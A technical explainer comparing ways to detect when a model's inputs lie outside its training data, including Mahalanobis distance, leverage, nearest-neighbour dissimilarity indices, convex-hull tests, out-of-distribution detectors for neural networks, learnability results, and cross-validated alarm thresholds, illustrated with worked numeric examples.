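Suppose floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.95 in the training data. A flat that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both is at (1.5, 1.5). A flat of the same size with unusually few rooms is at (1.5, −1.5). Both pass a range check, and both are 2.1 units from the centre in Euclidean distance. But the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is 2.3 for the first flat and 90 for the second.

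The difference arises because the standard deviation is 1.4 along the direction in which area and rooms rise together, but only 0.22 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The second flat is therefore about 9.5 standard deviations from the centre. For comparison, D² averages about 2 over the training data when there are two features, and about 50 when there are fifty.

The leverage in the linear model's interval formula is the same quantity on another scale:

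h = 1/n + D² ÷ (n − 1)

At x = 12 in the running example, D² is 4.45 and h is 1/11 + 4.45/10 = 0.536. The average leverage of the training inputs is p/n, where p is the number of fitted weights including the constant. A common rule flags an input when its leverage is more than three times that average. Here 3p/n is 6/11 = 0.545, so the rule narrowly fails to flag x = 12, even though the training inputs are one unit apart and x = 12 is two units past the last of them. More data from the same range would move the cutoff only slightly. With 1,001 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 10, the rule would start flagging at about x = 11.5 instead of 12.1.

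The Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on the units of the features. But calculating it requires inverting the covariance matrix S, which is impossible if there are at least as many features as training inputs or if one feature never varies. A few extreme training inputs can also inflate S and make other extreme inputs look ordinary. And the distance describes the data by one centre and one ellipse, which may be the wrong shape.

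### Distance to the nearest training input

Suppose a model predicts air pollution from two features, the eastward and northward speed of the wind. The training data cover 36 days, each with a wind of 10 metres per second from a different direction, spaced 10 degrees apart. On a plot, these inputs form a ring with an empty middle.

A calm day lies at the centre of the ring. Its leverage is 1/36, or 0.028, the lowest possible value and a third of the leverage of every training day. It also passes the range check and lies inside the convex hull. But the model has no data on still air, in which pollution often builds up.

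The distance to the nearest training input does reveal the gap:

d(x) = the smallest value of |x − xᵢ| over all training inputs

For the calm day this distance is 10 metres per second, while neighbouring training days are only 1.7 apart. The computer must calculate n distances for each new input instead of evaluating one formula, although faster search methods exist. The measure also shares the weaknesses of a nearest-neighbour model. It depends on the units, irrelevant features can dominate it, and with many features all the distances may be about equal.

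Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, tackled the problems of units and irrelevant features. They work on environmental maps, where a model fitted to scattered field samples predicts a quantity everywhere else. One of their examples is a global map of soil nematodes, which includes predictions for central Africa although none of the training samples came from there. Their dissimilarity index takes four steps:

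1. Standardise each feature, by subtracting its training average and dividing by its training standard deviation.
2. Multiply each standardised feature by its importance in the fitted model. For a random forest, they measure importance by how much the squared error rises when the computer shuffles that feature's values.
3. Find the Euclidean distance from the new input to the nearest training input.
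4. Divide it by the average distance between pairs of training inputs.

In their example with three features, the nearest training input is 2.46 away from the new input and the average distance between training inputs is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. An index of 0 means the new input matches a training input exactly. An index above 1 means it is farther from its nearest training input than training inputs are from each other on average.

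In the running example, the average distance between pairs of training inputs is 4, so the index at x = 12 is 2/4 = 0.5. Each training input is one unit from its nearest neighbour, so its index is 1/4 = 0.25. The index at x = 12 is therefore twice that of any training input, even though x = 12 passed the leverage rule.

With 1,001 training inputs between 0 and 10, the index at x = 12 would be 200 times the typical value within the training data. At x = 10.02 it would already be twice the typical value, though few analysts would worry about a prediction there. Dense data make the index very sensitive to distance, whether or not that distance matters for the prediction.

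When Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index for a training input, they ignore the other inputs held out in the same round of cross-validation. This matters when samples come in clusters. Ten soil samples from one field are nearly identical, so without this step each would be compared with a very close neighbour, and any input from a new field would seem unusually far from the training data.

They acknowledge that weighting by importance has no formal statistical justification, although it brought the index closer to the true errors in their simulated example. Weighting can also hide a difference between a new input and the training data. If every flat in the training data had electricity, a feature recording this would have no variation and no importance, and the analyst would have to leave it out. A house without electricity could then get an index of 0. A range check would catch this, which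 is a good reason to keep that simpler check alongside the index.

Another weakness is that the index changes if the analyst transforms a feature. Suppose the training flats have areas of 30, 60 and 120 square metres and the new one has 240. The nearest training flat is 120 away and the average distance between pairs of training flats is 60, so the index is 2. If the analyst takes base-2 logarithms of the areas, the nearest training flat is 1 away and the average distance is 4/3, so the index falls to 0.75. A decision tree would predict the same price for the new flat either way, because its splits depend only on the order of the areas.

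### How many training inputs are nearby

The nearest training input may be a single stray point. Suppose someone adds one training input at x = 30 to the running example. An input at x = 29 is now one unit from its nearest neighbour, just like the inputs between 0 and 10, and its index of 0.13 is typical of the training data. But the model has only one example in that whole region, and if its output was a mistake, no nearby example would reveal the error. (Leverage does better here. It is 0.79 at x = 29, above the new cut-off of 0.5.)

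Meyer and Pebesma listed this weakness themselves, and in December 2025 Meyer and three co-authors published a remedy. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, count the training inputs around the new one:

local density at x = the number of training inputs whose dissimilarity from x is at most r

Dissimilarity here is the weighted distance used in the index, divided by the same average. The radius r comes from the cross-validated training data. In the paper's illustration, three new inputs have 10, 1 and 0 training points within r. The first two could be equally far from their nearest training point.

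In the running example with the extra point, 7 training points lie within three units of x = 5, and 1 lies within three units of x = 29.

Schumacher and colleagues applied the count to a map of plant species richness in South America, based on 703 training plots. Across the map the count averaged 50 and ranged from 0 to 163. In the western Amazon, the dissimilarity index and the count were both low, which means that the training data included similar conditions, but only in a few plots.

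With the original eleven points, the count is 0 at both x = 14 and x = 300, so it can't rank inputs that lie farther than r from every training input, and an analyst needs the distance as well. The count also depends heavily on r. Computing it requires the distance from every new input to every training input, which can take very long for a large map, so Schumacher and colleagues suggest using a random subset of the training data or stopping the count at a maximum. They add that a low count doesn't always mean a poor prediction, because one example may be enough where the relation is simple and the noise is small.

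King and Zeng had proposed a similar measure for political science in 2006. They measured distance with a version of Gower's formula, which also handles yes-or-no features:

distance = average over the features of (absolute difference ÷ range of that feature)

A distance of 0.3 is 30% of the way across the data. They reported the share of the data within a chosen radius, which by default was roughly the average distance between pairs of observations. For example, they asked what would have happened if Poland had become an autocracy in 1990, and about a quarter of the country-years in their data were within 0.15 of that scenario. Only a few country-years were that close to the scenario in which Canada became an autocracy in 1996.

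A related approach estimates how common inputs like x are. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, describe a score that the statistician Giles Hooker proposed in 2004:

R(x) = U(x) ÷ (U(x) + P(x))

One measure of how far a new input x lies from the training data is R(x) = U(x) / (U(x) + P(x)), where P(x) is the density of the training data at x and U(x) is the density of points spread uniformly over the feature ranges. If R(x) is above 0.5, uniform points are more common at x than training inputs. An analyst can estimate R by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from randomly drawn uniform points. This becomes unreliable with many features, because the random points leave most of the space empty.

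Scholbeck and colleagues also mention a measure built into random forests, the share of trees in which two inputs land in the same leaf. This measure probably works poorly for distant inputs. In the running example, x = 30 shares a leaf with the training input at x = 10 in every tree, so by this measure the two are identical.

### Testing whether an input is inside the convex hull

An input lies inside the convex hull if it is a weighted average of training inputs, with no negative weights:

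x = Σ γᵢxᵢ, where every γᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ γᵢ = 1

In the running example, 4.5 is inside because it is half of 4 plus half of 5, and 12 is outside because no average of numbers up to 10 can equal 12. The 50-year-old Hispanic patient is also outside by this test. If a feature equals 1 for Hispanic patients and 0 for others, only Hispanic patients can contribute to an average in which it equals 1, and their average age can't exceed 40.

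For a long time, analysts could not apply this test to more than a few features because they tried to compute the hull's surface first. With n inputs and k features, the surface can have on the order of n^(k/2) faces, which is 10 billion for 100 inputs and 10 features. King and Zeng avoided this step by noticing that the conditions above, k + 1 linear equations with no negative weights, form a standard linear programming problem. Existing software can quickly determine whether any set of weights satisfies them.

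A yes-or-no answer treats x = 10.01 and x = 300 alike. Yousefzadeh and Cao therefore calculate the distance to the nearest point of the hull as well:

distance to the hull = the smallest value of |x − Σ γᵢxᵢ|, with the same conditions on the weights

Subtracting that nearest point from x shows which features differ, and by how much. In the running example, the nearest point is always 10, so the distance is 2 at x = 12 and 20 at x = 30.

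The ring of windy days shows how much the measures' results can differ. The table compares a calm day, a day with a 10 m/s wind from halfway between two recorded directions, and a day with a 30 m/s wind from a recorded direction.

| New day | Range check | Leverage (cut-off 0.25) | Nearest training day | Training days within 3 m/s | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Inside | 0.03 | 10 m/s away | 0 | Inside |
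| 10 m/s, new direction | Inside | 0.08 | 0.9 m/s away | 4 | Outside by 0.04 m/s |
| 30 m/s | Outside | 0.53 | 20 m/s away | 0 | Outside by 20 m/s |

The hull test misjudges the first two days. It passes the calm day, which is unlike any day in the training data, and flags the day with a 10 m/s wind, which is very similar to its neighbours. The windy day falls outside the hull because the hull's edge runs straight from one training day to the next, while the ring curves outward between them.

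King and Zeng acknowledged that the hull can contain empty regions and recommended also measuring distance to the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues expect many such regions when features are numerous or correlated. A stray training input also extends the hull across empty space. With the extra point at x = 30, the hull runs from 0 to 30 and includes x = 20, which is ten units from the nearest training input.

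### The dispute over false alarms

Many political scientists ask questions such as what would happen if every full democracy became an autocracy and every autocracy a full democracy. King and Zeng made this switch in a widely used dataset of 5,814 country-years and found that only 28.4% of the switched cases were inside the convex hull of the original data. They concluded that answers for the rest would depend heavily on the choice of model.

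Sambanis and Michaelides based their complaint about false alarms on simulations. The test often flagged extrapolation in these simulations even though the estimates had no risk of extrapolation bias. False alarms became more common as the number of observations fell relative to the number of variables, which they called the "n/k problem". They judged the test too strict for many political science datasets.

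In their reply, King and Zeng reran the simulation and measured the average distance from each observation to its closest match in the comparison group. This distance also grew with fewer observations or more variables, so the hull test was detecting a real change in the data. To show how empty such data are, they gave the example of ten variables, each divided into ten bands. That makes 10 billion combinations, and 1,000 observations can fill at most one in ten million of them.

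Both sides can be right because they asked different questions. Sambanis and Michaelides asked whether an estimate would be biased, and it need not be if the model is correct. King and Zeng asked how much the data near the question could help identify the correct model. Their reply defends the hull test as a sign of thin evidence but doesn't show that predictions outside the hull are wrong. They agree that the test is irrelevant to anyone who already knows the true model.

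Machine-learning researchers later had a similar argument about data with far more features. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that with more than about 100 features, a new input almost never falls inside the hull, even if it comes from the same source as the training data. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost always falls inside the hull of N training points if N is above the following value, and almost never if N is below it:

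N = 2^(d/2) ÷ d

For d = 100 this is about 11 trillion.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its surface. The outer tenth of the radius contains 19% of a disc's area in two dimensions, but more than 99.99% of a ball's volume in 100 dimensions. In high dimensions, nearly every point is therefore close to the edge, with few training points farther out to enclose it.

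Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. They reduced each picture to a few numbers, each a random weighted sum of its pixels, and compared 100,000 test pictures with a million training pictures. The share of test pictures inside the hull of the training pictures was 81% with 10 numbers, 48% with 20 and 22% with 30.

The problem remains even when the data have a simple underlying structure. In another experiment, all the inputs lay along a single curve that wound through many dimensions, and the number of training inputs needed to keep new ones inside the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. The ring is a small example, since the wind direction alone determines every training input, but a day with a new direction falls outside the hull. The distance to the nearest training input works much better for such data because a new point on the curve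 has close neighbours along it.

Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the convex hull of the training data does not indicate a poor prediction, because image classifiers do very well on test pictures that are nearly all outside it. Checking whether an input is inside the hull is uninformative when there are more features than training inputs. As *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains, the training inputs then all lie in a flat slice of the input space, and almost every new input falls outside that slice and therefore outside the hull.

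Yousefzadeh and Cao answered in *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* (2022). They accept the result for more than 100 features but point out that many applications have only 10 to 50. They also argue that extrapolation isn't trivial just because it is common, and that what matters is how far an input lies outside the hull and in which direction. *Over-parameterization* (2022) takes a similar position on images, finding the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited" even with 64 features.

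Their main evidence comes from over a million records of HIV-positive patients in the US veterans' health system, with 23 features each. They held out a fifth of the records, and about 15% of these were outside the hull of the rest. One fairly typical case was a 59-year-old man with a body mass index of 15.6 and a kidney filtration rate of 5 (below 60 indicates kidney disease). The nearest point in the hull was an average of other patients, with an age of 54, a body mass index of 19.9 and a filtration rate of 88, which a doctor would treat as an entirely different case.

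The example supports their argument that the direction matters, but it also shows that the direction depends heavily on units. The distance they report for this patient, 189, matches the Euclidean distance in the features' original units. The difference in platelet count, 256 against 133, accounts for about 42% of the squared distance. The difference in creatinine, another measure of kidney function, accounts for only 0.3%, although the patient's level was ten times as high as at the nearest point (10.9 against 1.1). The features need standardising before the nearest point is calculated, because that point depends on the units, even though whether a patient is outside the hull does not.

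Some of their other figures also need careful interpretation. In a census dataset used to predict income, 52% of the test cases were outside the hull, but they used a stricter test than usual, which did not allow averages that mixed categories, such as half nurse and half farmer. In a credit dataset, 54% were outside. The applicant they describe has a debt ratio of −8, which is probably a code for missing data, since the ratio can't be negative. If so, treating it as a number distorts both the hull and the distances.

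The hull test can still single out a minority of inputs for a closer look when there are a few dozen features, as it did with the patient records. With hundreds of features, it flags almost every input, and only measures of distance can distinguish between inputs. Neither result shows how much worse the predictions are for flagged inputs. Yousefzadeh and Cao consider a demand for such evidence irrelevant. They compare disclosing extrapolation to publishing a government's spending, which lets people look for misuse without implying that all spending is improper.

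### Where a stated domain is already required

Chemists use models that predict a compound's toxicity or other activity from its structure. Under OECD guidance, such a model is valid for regulatory use only if its developers define its "applicability domain", the range of compounds for which they consider its predictions reliable. There is no standard method for defining this domain. Chemists use feature ranges, convex hulls, leverage, distances to known compounds and density estimates.

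Yousefzadeh and Cao proposed a similar rule for the European Union's AI Act while it was still a draft. Every decision by an AI system would come with a statement of whether the model had extrapolated and, if so, in what respects. A model with hundreds of features would extrapolate for almost everyone, so the useful information would be in what respects it had done so.

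## Measuring distance for images and text

Distances between raw feature values are a poor guide to meaning when the features are pixels or word counts. Suppose a row of six pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1). Shifting the stripes by one pixel changes every value, so the two rows are √6 ≈ 2.45 apart. A grey row, with 0.5 everywhere, is only 1.22 from the original, although it has no stripes.

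Text has the same problem. "The drug lowers blood pressure" and "the drug raises blood pressure" differ in one word, so the Euclidean distance between their word counts is 1.4. "This medicine reduces hypertension" means almost the same as the first sentence but shares no words with it, so the distance between those two is 3.

Pixel distance can still work when the images line up. The one-neighbour classifier in EPFL's notes did well on handwritten digits. The digits are all centred and about the same size, so they vary much less than ordinary photographs.

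### Why a density model can prefer foreign images

Density models, which estimate how common different images are, can fail to detect images unlike their training data. An analyst could use such a model instead of measuring distance, and raise an alarm when a new image has a low density. But in 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that several kinds of density model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles, even though the training data contained no photographs of house numbers.

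For example, suppose the training inputs have 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at an input is proportional to e^(−d²/2), where d is its distance from the centre, and d² averages 100 over the training data. For unfamiliar inputs with the same means but a standard deviation of 0.5, d² averages only 25, so their density under the training distribution is typically higher than that of the training inputs by a factor of about e^37.5, or 20 million billion.

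A better density model wouldn't help, because this calculation uses the exact density. The density is highest at the centre, but there is so little space near the centre that training inputs almost never fall there. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the house numbers, whose pixel values average about the same as the training photographs' but vary less. Leverage failed in the same way on the calm day at the centre of the ring of windy days.

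### Features inside a trained network

A detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors for images use learned features, which are numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its answer. In an image classifier, the features usually come from the last layer before the class scores, and there may be 1,000 or 2,000 of them. Each class score is a weighted sum of the features, so training tends to give images of the same class similar features, even when their pixels are very different.

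A language model also turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and the same distance formulas apply. But the benchmark results below are all for images, so they are only weak evidence about text.

### The baseline: the classifier's own confidence

The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017, doesn't measure distance. It uses a classifier's highest class probability as the score and flags an input when that score falls below a threshold. This is Chow's ambiguity rule applied to a neural network, so it has the same weakness on distant inputs.

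A variant called the energy score uses the size of the class scores as well as the gaps between them:

energy score = log Σ e^(score of class k), over all classes k

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, follow the convention that a higher energy score means a more familiar input. With two classes, class scores of 10 and 0 give the same probabilities as class scores of 2 and −8. The energy scores for these two inputs are 10 and 2, so a detector that uses energy can tell them apart.

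Researchers usually compare detectors by setting each threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass. They then report the miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass.

### Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured distance to the centre of each class instead of to one centre for all the data. Their basic method has four steps:

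1. Run every training image through the network and record its learned features, φ(x).
2. Average the features within each class c to get its centre, μ_c.
3. Subtract the class centre from each image's features, and calculate one covariance matrix S from all these differences.
4. For a new image, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class and keep the smallest:

D_c² = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀS⁻¹(φ(x) − μ_c)

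The method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. If two classes are also equally common, then

log-odds of class 1 against class 2 = (D₂² − D₁²) ÷ 2

This is a linear function of the features, as in an ordinary classifier. Confidence depends on the difference between the squared distances to the two centres, whereas the detector uses the smaller of the two, so confidence can be high even when an image is far from both centres. Suppose there are two independent features with standard deviation 1, and the centres are (4, 0) for cats and (0, 4) for dogs. An image at (20, 0) has a squared distance of 256 from the cat centre and 416 from the dog centre. The log-odds are 80, so "cat" is practically certain, yet the image is 16 standard deviations from the average cat.

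Lee and colleagues tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with images of house numbers as the unfamiliar ones. The miss rate was 67.5% for confidence and 45.5% for the basic distance. It fell to 3.6% when they first altered each image slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class, then combined distances from several layers. They used validation samples to weight the layers, so the method may do worse on other kinds of unfamiliar images.

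### Distance to the k-th nearest training image

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the assumption of normal distributions, which their features had failed in a statistical test. Their method is:

1. Divide each training image's learned features by their length, z = φ(x) ÷ |φ(x)|, and store the result.
2. Do the same for the new image.
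3. Calculate the Euclidean distance from the new image to every stored one and sort the distances.
4. Raise an alarm if the k-th smallest distance is above the threshold.

After the division, only the direction of the features matters. Suppose a familiar image and its nearest training image both have features of length 20, with an angle of 10 degrees between them. An unfamiliar image has features of length 2, and its nearest training image has features of length 3, at an angle of 60 degrees. Without normalisation, the familiar pair is 3.5 apart and the unfamiliar pair is 2.6 apart. After normalisation, the distances are 0.17 and 1. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, normalisation cut the miss rate by 61 percentage points.

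With a large k, one odd training image can't make the region around it look familiar. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their method worked about as well when they stored only a random 1% of ImageNet and reduced k to 10.

On ImageNet, the average miss rate was 67% for confidence, 55% for nearest neighbours and 87% for Mahalanobis distance. The nearest-neighbour rate ranged from 11% on pictures of textures to 78% on pictures of places. With a training method that explicitly pulls images of the same class together, the miss rate was 38% for nearest neighbours and 63% for Mahalanobis distance.

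### The fault that Mahalanobis++ repairs

Later work reversed that ranking. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that Mahalanobis detectors often fail because the lengths of the feature vectors vary too much. If the feature vectors of a class followed a normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions, their lengths would be nearly equal. In most of the networks they examined, the lengths varied widely both within and between classes, so a single covariance matrix fits many of the classes badly.

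Images with short feature vectors also tend to be measured as close to the training data. With 1,024 features, the squared distance from a training image to its own class centre averages about 1,024. An image whose features are all close to zero can easily be nearer to a centre than that, just as the house numbers could have a higher density than the training photographs.

Müller and Hein demonstrated the effect by rescaling the features of unfamiliar images. The detector caught every unfamiliar image when they doubled the features' lengths, but none when they halved the lengths or set all the features to zero. This explains some failures on blank and single-colour images, which often produce short features. Depending on the network, the detector missed more than 10% of the images in 5, 10 or 14 of 17 sets of simple synthetic images.

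The fix is to divide every feature vector by its length before calculating the centres, covariance matrix and distances. With this change, none of the three networks failed on any of the 17 sets. Normalisation also lowered the average miss rate on ordinary photographs for 41 of 44 ImageNet networks. Two of the three exceptions were trained with a recipe that already produces features of similar length.

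Feature length isn't a reliable way to detect unfamiliar images, because they can have longer or shorter features than familiar ones. Sun and colleagues observed longer features for familiar images, whereas Müller and Hein found that natural unfamiliar images often had longer ones.

### Benchmarks for near and far images

Researchers usually report results separately for "near" images, which resemble the training classes, and "far" ones. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe how OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, separates the two. For CIFAR, near images show similar kinds of object, and far ones show things like digits, textures or scenes. For ImageNet, the split depends on how hard the images are to detect, so near images have higher miss rates partly by definition.

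The table gives Müller and Hein's miss rates, averaged over the 44 ImageNet networks.

| Detector | Near images | Far images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| Energy score | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| k-th nearest neighbour, normalised | 69.5% | 35.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 52.9% | 23.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 53.3% | 29.3% |

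(The relative version subtracts the squared distance to the centre of all the training data, so that it measures closeness to a class beyond closeness to images in general.)

Normalised Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average miss rate of the 16 detectors compared, for both near and far images. Nearest-neighbour distance beat classifier confidence on far images but not on near ones. This is probably because a near image has many close neighbours but can still lower the classifier's confidence by resembling more than one class. Even the best detector missed over half the near images. Some test sets contain images of familiar classes by mistake, which inflates the miss rates. On NINCO, a near set that researchers had cleaned of such images, normalised Mahalanobis distance missed 43% and confidence missed 59%.

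The choice of network matters even more than the choice of detector. With normalised Mahalanobis distance, the miss rate across the 44 networks ranged from 29% to 72% on near images and from 10% to 43% on far images.

Some newer detectors modify the energy score. ReAct caps unusually large features before calculating it. Hassan and colleagues multiply the score by a factor based on how strongly the image activates the network's last feature maps. They take this factor from the maps before the network averages each one into a single feature. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network and mostly far images, they report miss rates of 65% for confidence, 31% for ReAct and 17% for ReAct with their factor. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the rates were 58%, 30% and 13%. On near images from CIFAR-100, their method was only marginally better than the best earlier one.

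Choosing a detector from such figures alone would be unwise. In Müller and Hein's tests, ReAct missed 99% of far images with a ResNet-50. The two papers used different test sets, but a gap this large probably comes from differences in how the networks were trained. Progress on the standard benchmarks may also be slowing. Park and colleagues report that their detector, which measures how sharply the network's output curves around an input, improves the miss rate by an average of 2.3% over earlier methods.

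### Feature collapse

All these detectors depend on the network having kept the information that makes an input unfamiliar. Suppose a network sorts tomatoes into ripe and unripe, and colour is enough to do this perfectly. Training doesn't require the network to record shape, so a red car may end up with the same features as a ripe tomato, which researchers call feature collapse. Any detector that uses only those features must then give the car and the tomato the same score. Feature collapse resembles the earlier case of the house without electricity, where the dissimilarity index ignored a feature that had never varied in training.

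Collapse is probably one reason near images are so hard. Hassan and colleagues attribute their small gain on CIFAR-100 to its learned features being similar to those of CIFAR-10. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, shows pictures of clothing for which a network trained on handwritten digits has very low uncertainty. This evidence is less direct, because it comes from the network's output rather than the distance between features.

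Earlier layers may hold information that the last one discards. Lee and colleagues found that distances in earlier layers often separated unfamiliar images better than distances in the last. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found instead that single earlier layers rarely beat the last one. But they calculated a confidence score at each layer by reusing the network's final step, which may not be able to use everything an earlier layer contains.

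Combining layers helped more in their tests, especially with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and a weak match with every phrase suggests that the image is unfamiliar. With ImageNet's classes, combining layers cut the average miss rate from 46% to 29% for one version of CLIP and from 42% to 31% for another, but the second version's miss rate rose from 37% to 46% on one of the four test sets.

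Training on more varied data can also make a network keep more information. In Müller and Hein's results, one large network missed 54% of near images after training on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. A version first trained on a larger collection with about 21,000 classes missed 31%. This comparison could exaggerate the benefit, because some of the supposedly unfamiliar objects may have been in the larger collection.

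### No detector works for every unfamiliar distribution

Even a network that discarded nothing would not make a universal detector possible. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend results that they first published in 2022. They consider a method that learns from n labelled familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. It must then classify familiar inputs and detect unfamiliar ones, which make up an unknown share of the test data. Detection counts as learnable if, for every allowed pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions,

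average error of the learned rule − lowest error of any rule in the chosen family ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) is the same for all the pairs and shrinks to zero as n grows.

Their first impossibility result allows all pairs, including those in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. A small example shows why allowing overlap leads to impossibility. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and unfamiliar inputs all come from just one of the ten unit intervals in that range. The error is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Anyone who knew the interval could reject only inputs from it, for an error of (10% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 5%.

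The training data are the same for all ten possible intervals, so the learned rule must be too. A rule that rejects a share r of the range has a false-alarm rate of r and a miss rate, averaged over the ten intervals, of 1 − r. The average error is therefore 50% for every rule, however many familiar examples it is trained on, and in at least one of the ten cases the error is 50% or more.

Fang and colleagues proved that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are kept separate, detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected neural networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are far too many possible images for the guarantee to be useful.

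Detectors may still work in particular settings despite these results. Fang and colleagues give conditions under which detection is learnable, and argue that these can hold when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training classes in both content and style. Sun and colleagues proved that their nearest-neighbour rule matches the best possible rule, with densities estimated from the data, if unfamiliar inputs are equally likely anywhere that familiar ones are rare. That assumption excludes the ten-interval example, where the unfamiliar inputs fall among the familiar ones.

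Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability, which broadly allows the number of examples needed to vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under this requirement, and they give a learning algorithm for every case where detection is learnable. Detection remains unlearnable in the ten-interval example, because no number of familiar examples shows which interval to reject.

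## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

No detector can catch every kind of unfamiliar input, but an analyst can choose a threshold with a clear meaning and then measure how often the alarm is wrong. Both tasks rely on cross-validation, which splits the training data into groups called folds. Each fold is left out in turn, and the model is fitted to the rest and its error measured on the omitted fold.

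### Taking the threshold from the folds

Meyer and Pebesma set a threshold for their dissimilarity index (the rescaled, weighted distance to the nearest training input) in four steps:

1. Split the training data into the folds used for cross-validation.
2. For each training example, find the nearest example in a different fold and calculate the index from that distance.
3. Take a high quantile of these values as the threshold, such as the value that 95% of them do not exceed.
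4. Raise an alarm for any new input whose index is above the threshold.

Step 2 skips the example's own fold because cross-validation also left out that fold when predicting the example. The index values therefore show how far each example was from the training data when cross-validation measured the model's error on it. If a new input has an index below the threshold, cross-validation has tested the model at similar distances. Above the threshold, the cross-validated error cannot be used to estimate the model's error on that input.

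In the running example, if each of the eleven inputs is its own fold, every input is one unit from its nearest neighbour and has an index of 0.25, so the alarm starts just above x = 11. If the folds are instead 0 to 2, 3 to 5, 6 to 8, and 9 to 10, the input x = 0 is three units from the nearest input outside its fold. This raises the threshold to 0.75, and the alarm starts just above x = 13. The input x = 12 therefore raises an alarm only with the first set of folds, although the data are the same.

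### Why the folds should imitate deployment

The right folds make cross-validation resemble the model's future use. In the earlier example of ten soil samples from each field, random folds leave nearly every sample with a close neighbour from its own field in another fold. The threshold is then so tight that most new fields trigger an alarm, and the error estimate is too low because it measures how well the model predicts fields it already has data on. Leaving out whole fields corrects both the threshold and the error estimate.

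Meyer and Pebesma showed this on a simulated map with 500 sample points in 50 clusters. The cross-validated error was 0.021 with random folds and 0.039 when they left out whole clusters. The true errors inside the corresponding accepted regions were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was about right for its own region. But the region for random folds was much smaller, and the estimate of 0.021 would have been wrong for most of the map.

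The difference can be large with real data too. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, mapped the number of plant species across South America from clustered survey plots. The same model's typical error was 24.2 species with random folds and 33.3 with folds that resembled the prediction task. The share of variation it accounted for fell from 71% to 47%.

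To build these folds, the computer finds the distance from each place on the map to its nearest survey plot. It then tries many ways of grouping the plots and keeps the one in which the distances between left-out and remaining plots best match the distribution of those map distances. The choice of folds also affected which model looked best. Cutting the features from 11 to 5 reduced the error from 33.3 to 32.0 with the matched folds, but with random folds the 11-feature model did slightly better.

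Folds can also be too far apart. If the samples cover the area evenly, leaving out large blocks makes cross-validation harder than the real task, so the error estimate is too high and the threshold too loose. The software that Meyer and colleagues describe plots the two sets of distances so an analyst can compare them. It normally uses distances on the ground, which are only a stand-in for differences between features.

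### Testing the threshold on 972 simulated maps

To choose the quantile, Meyer and Pebesma needed maps on which they knew the true output everywhere. They invented 81 quantities that depended on Europe's climate in different ways. They sampled each quantity at 25, 50, 75 and 100 random places, three times for each sample size, which gave 972 prediction tasks. For each task, they fitted a random forest and compared its cross-validated error with its true error, both measured as root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error).

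Of the six quantiles they tried, 0.95 worked best. With it, the error inside the accepted region differed from the cross-validated error by only 0.002 on average, while the error outside was much larger. In the task they described in detail, where outputs ran from 0 to 1, the error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the region and 0.38 outside. They recommended this quantile with reservations because all 972 tasks had a similar design.

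In the 2021 journal version, Meyer and Pebesma replaced the quantile with the largest index value left after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. For example, if the middle half of the values runs from 0.2 to 0.4, the threshold is the largest value no higher than 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. In the detailed task, this raised the threshold from 0.59 to 0.64. The new rule is still the default in the software's manual, *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2026).

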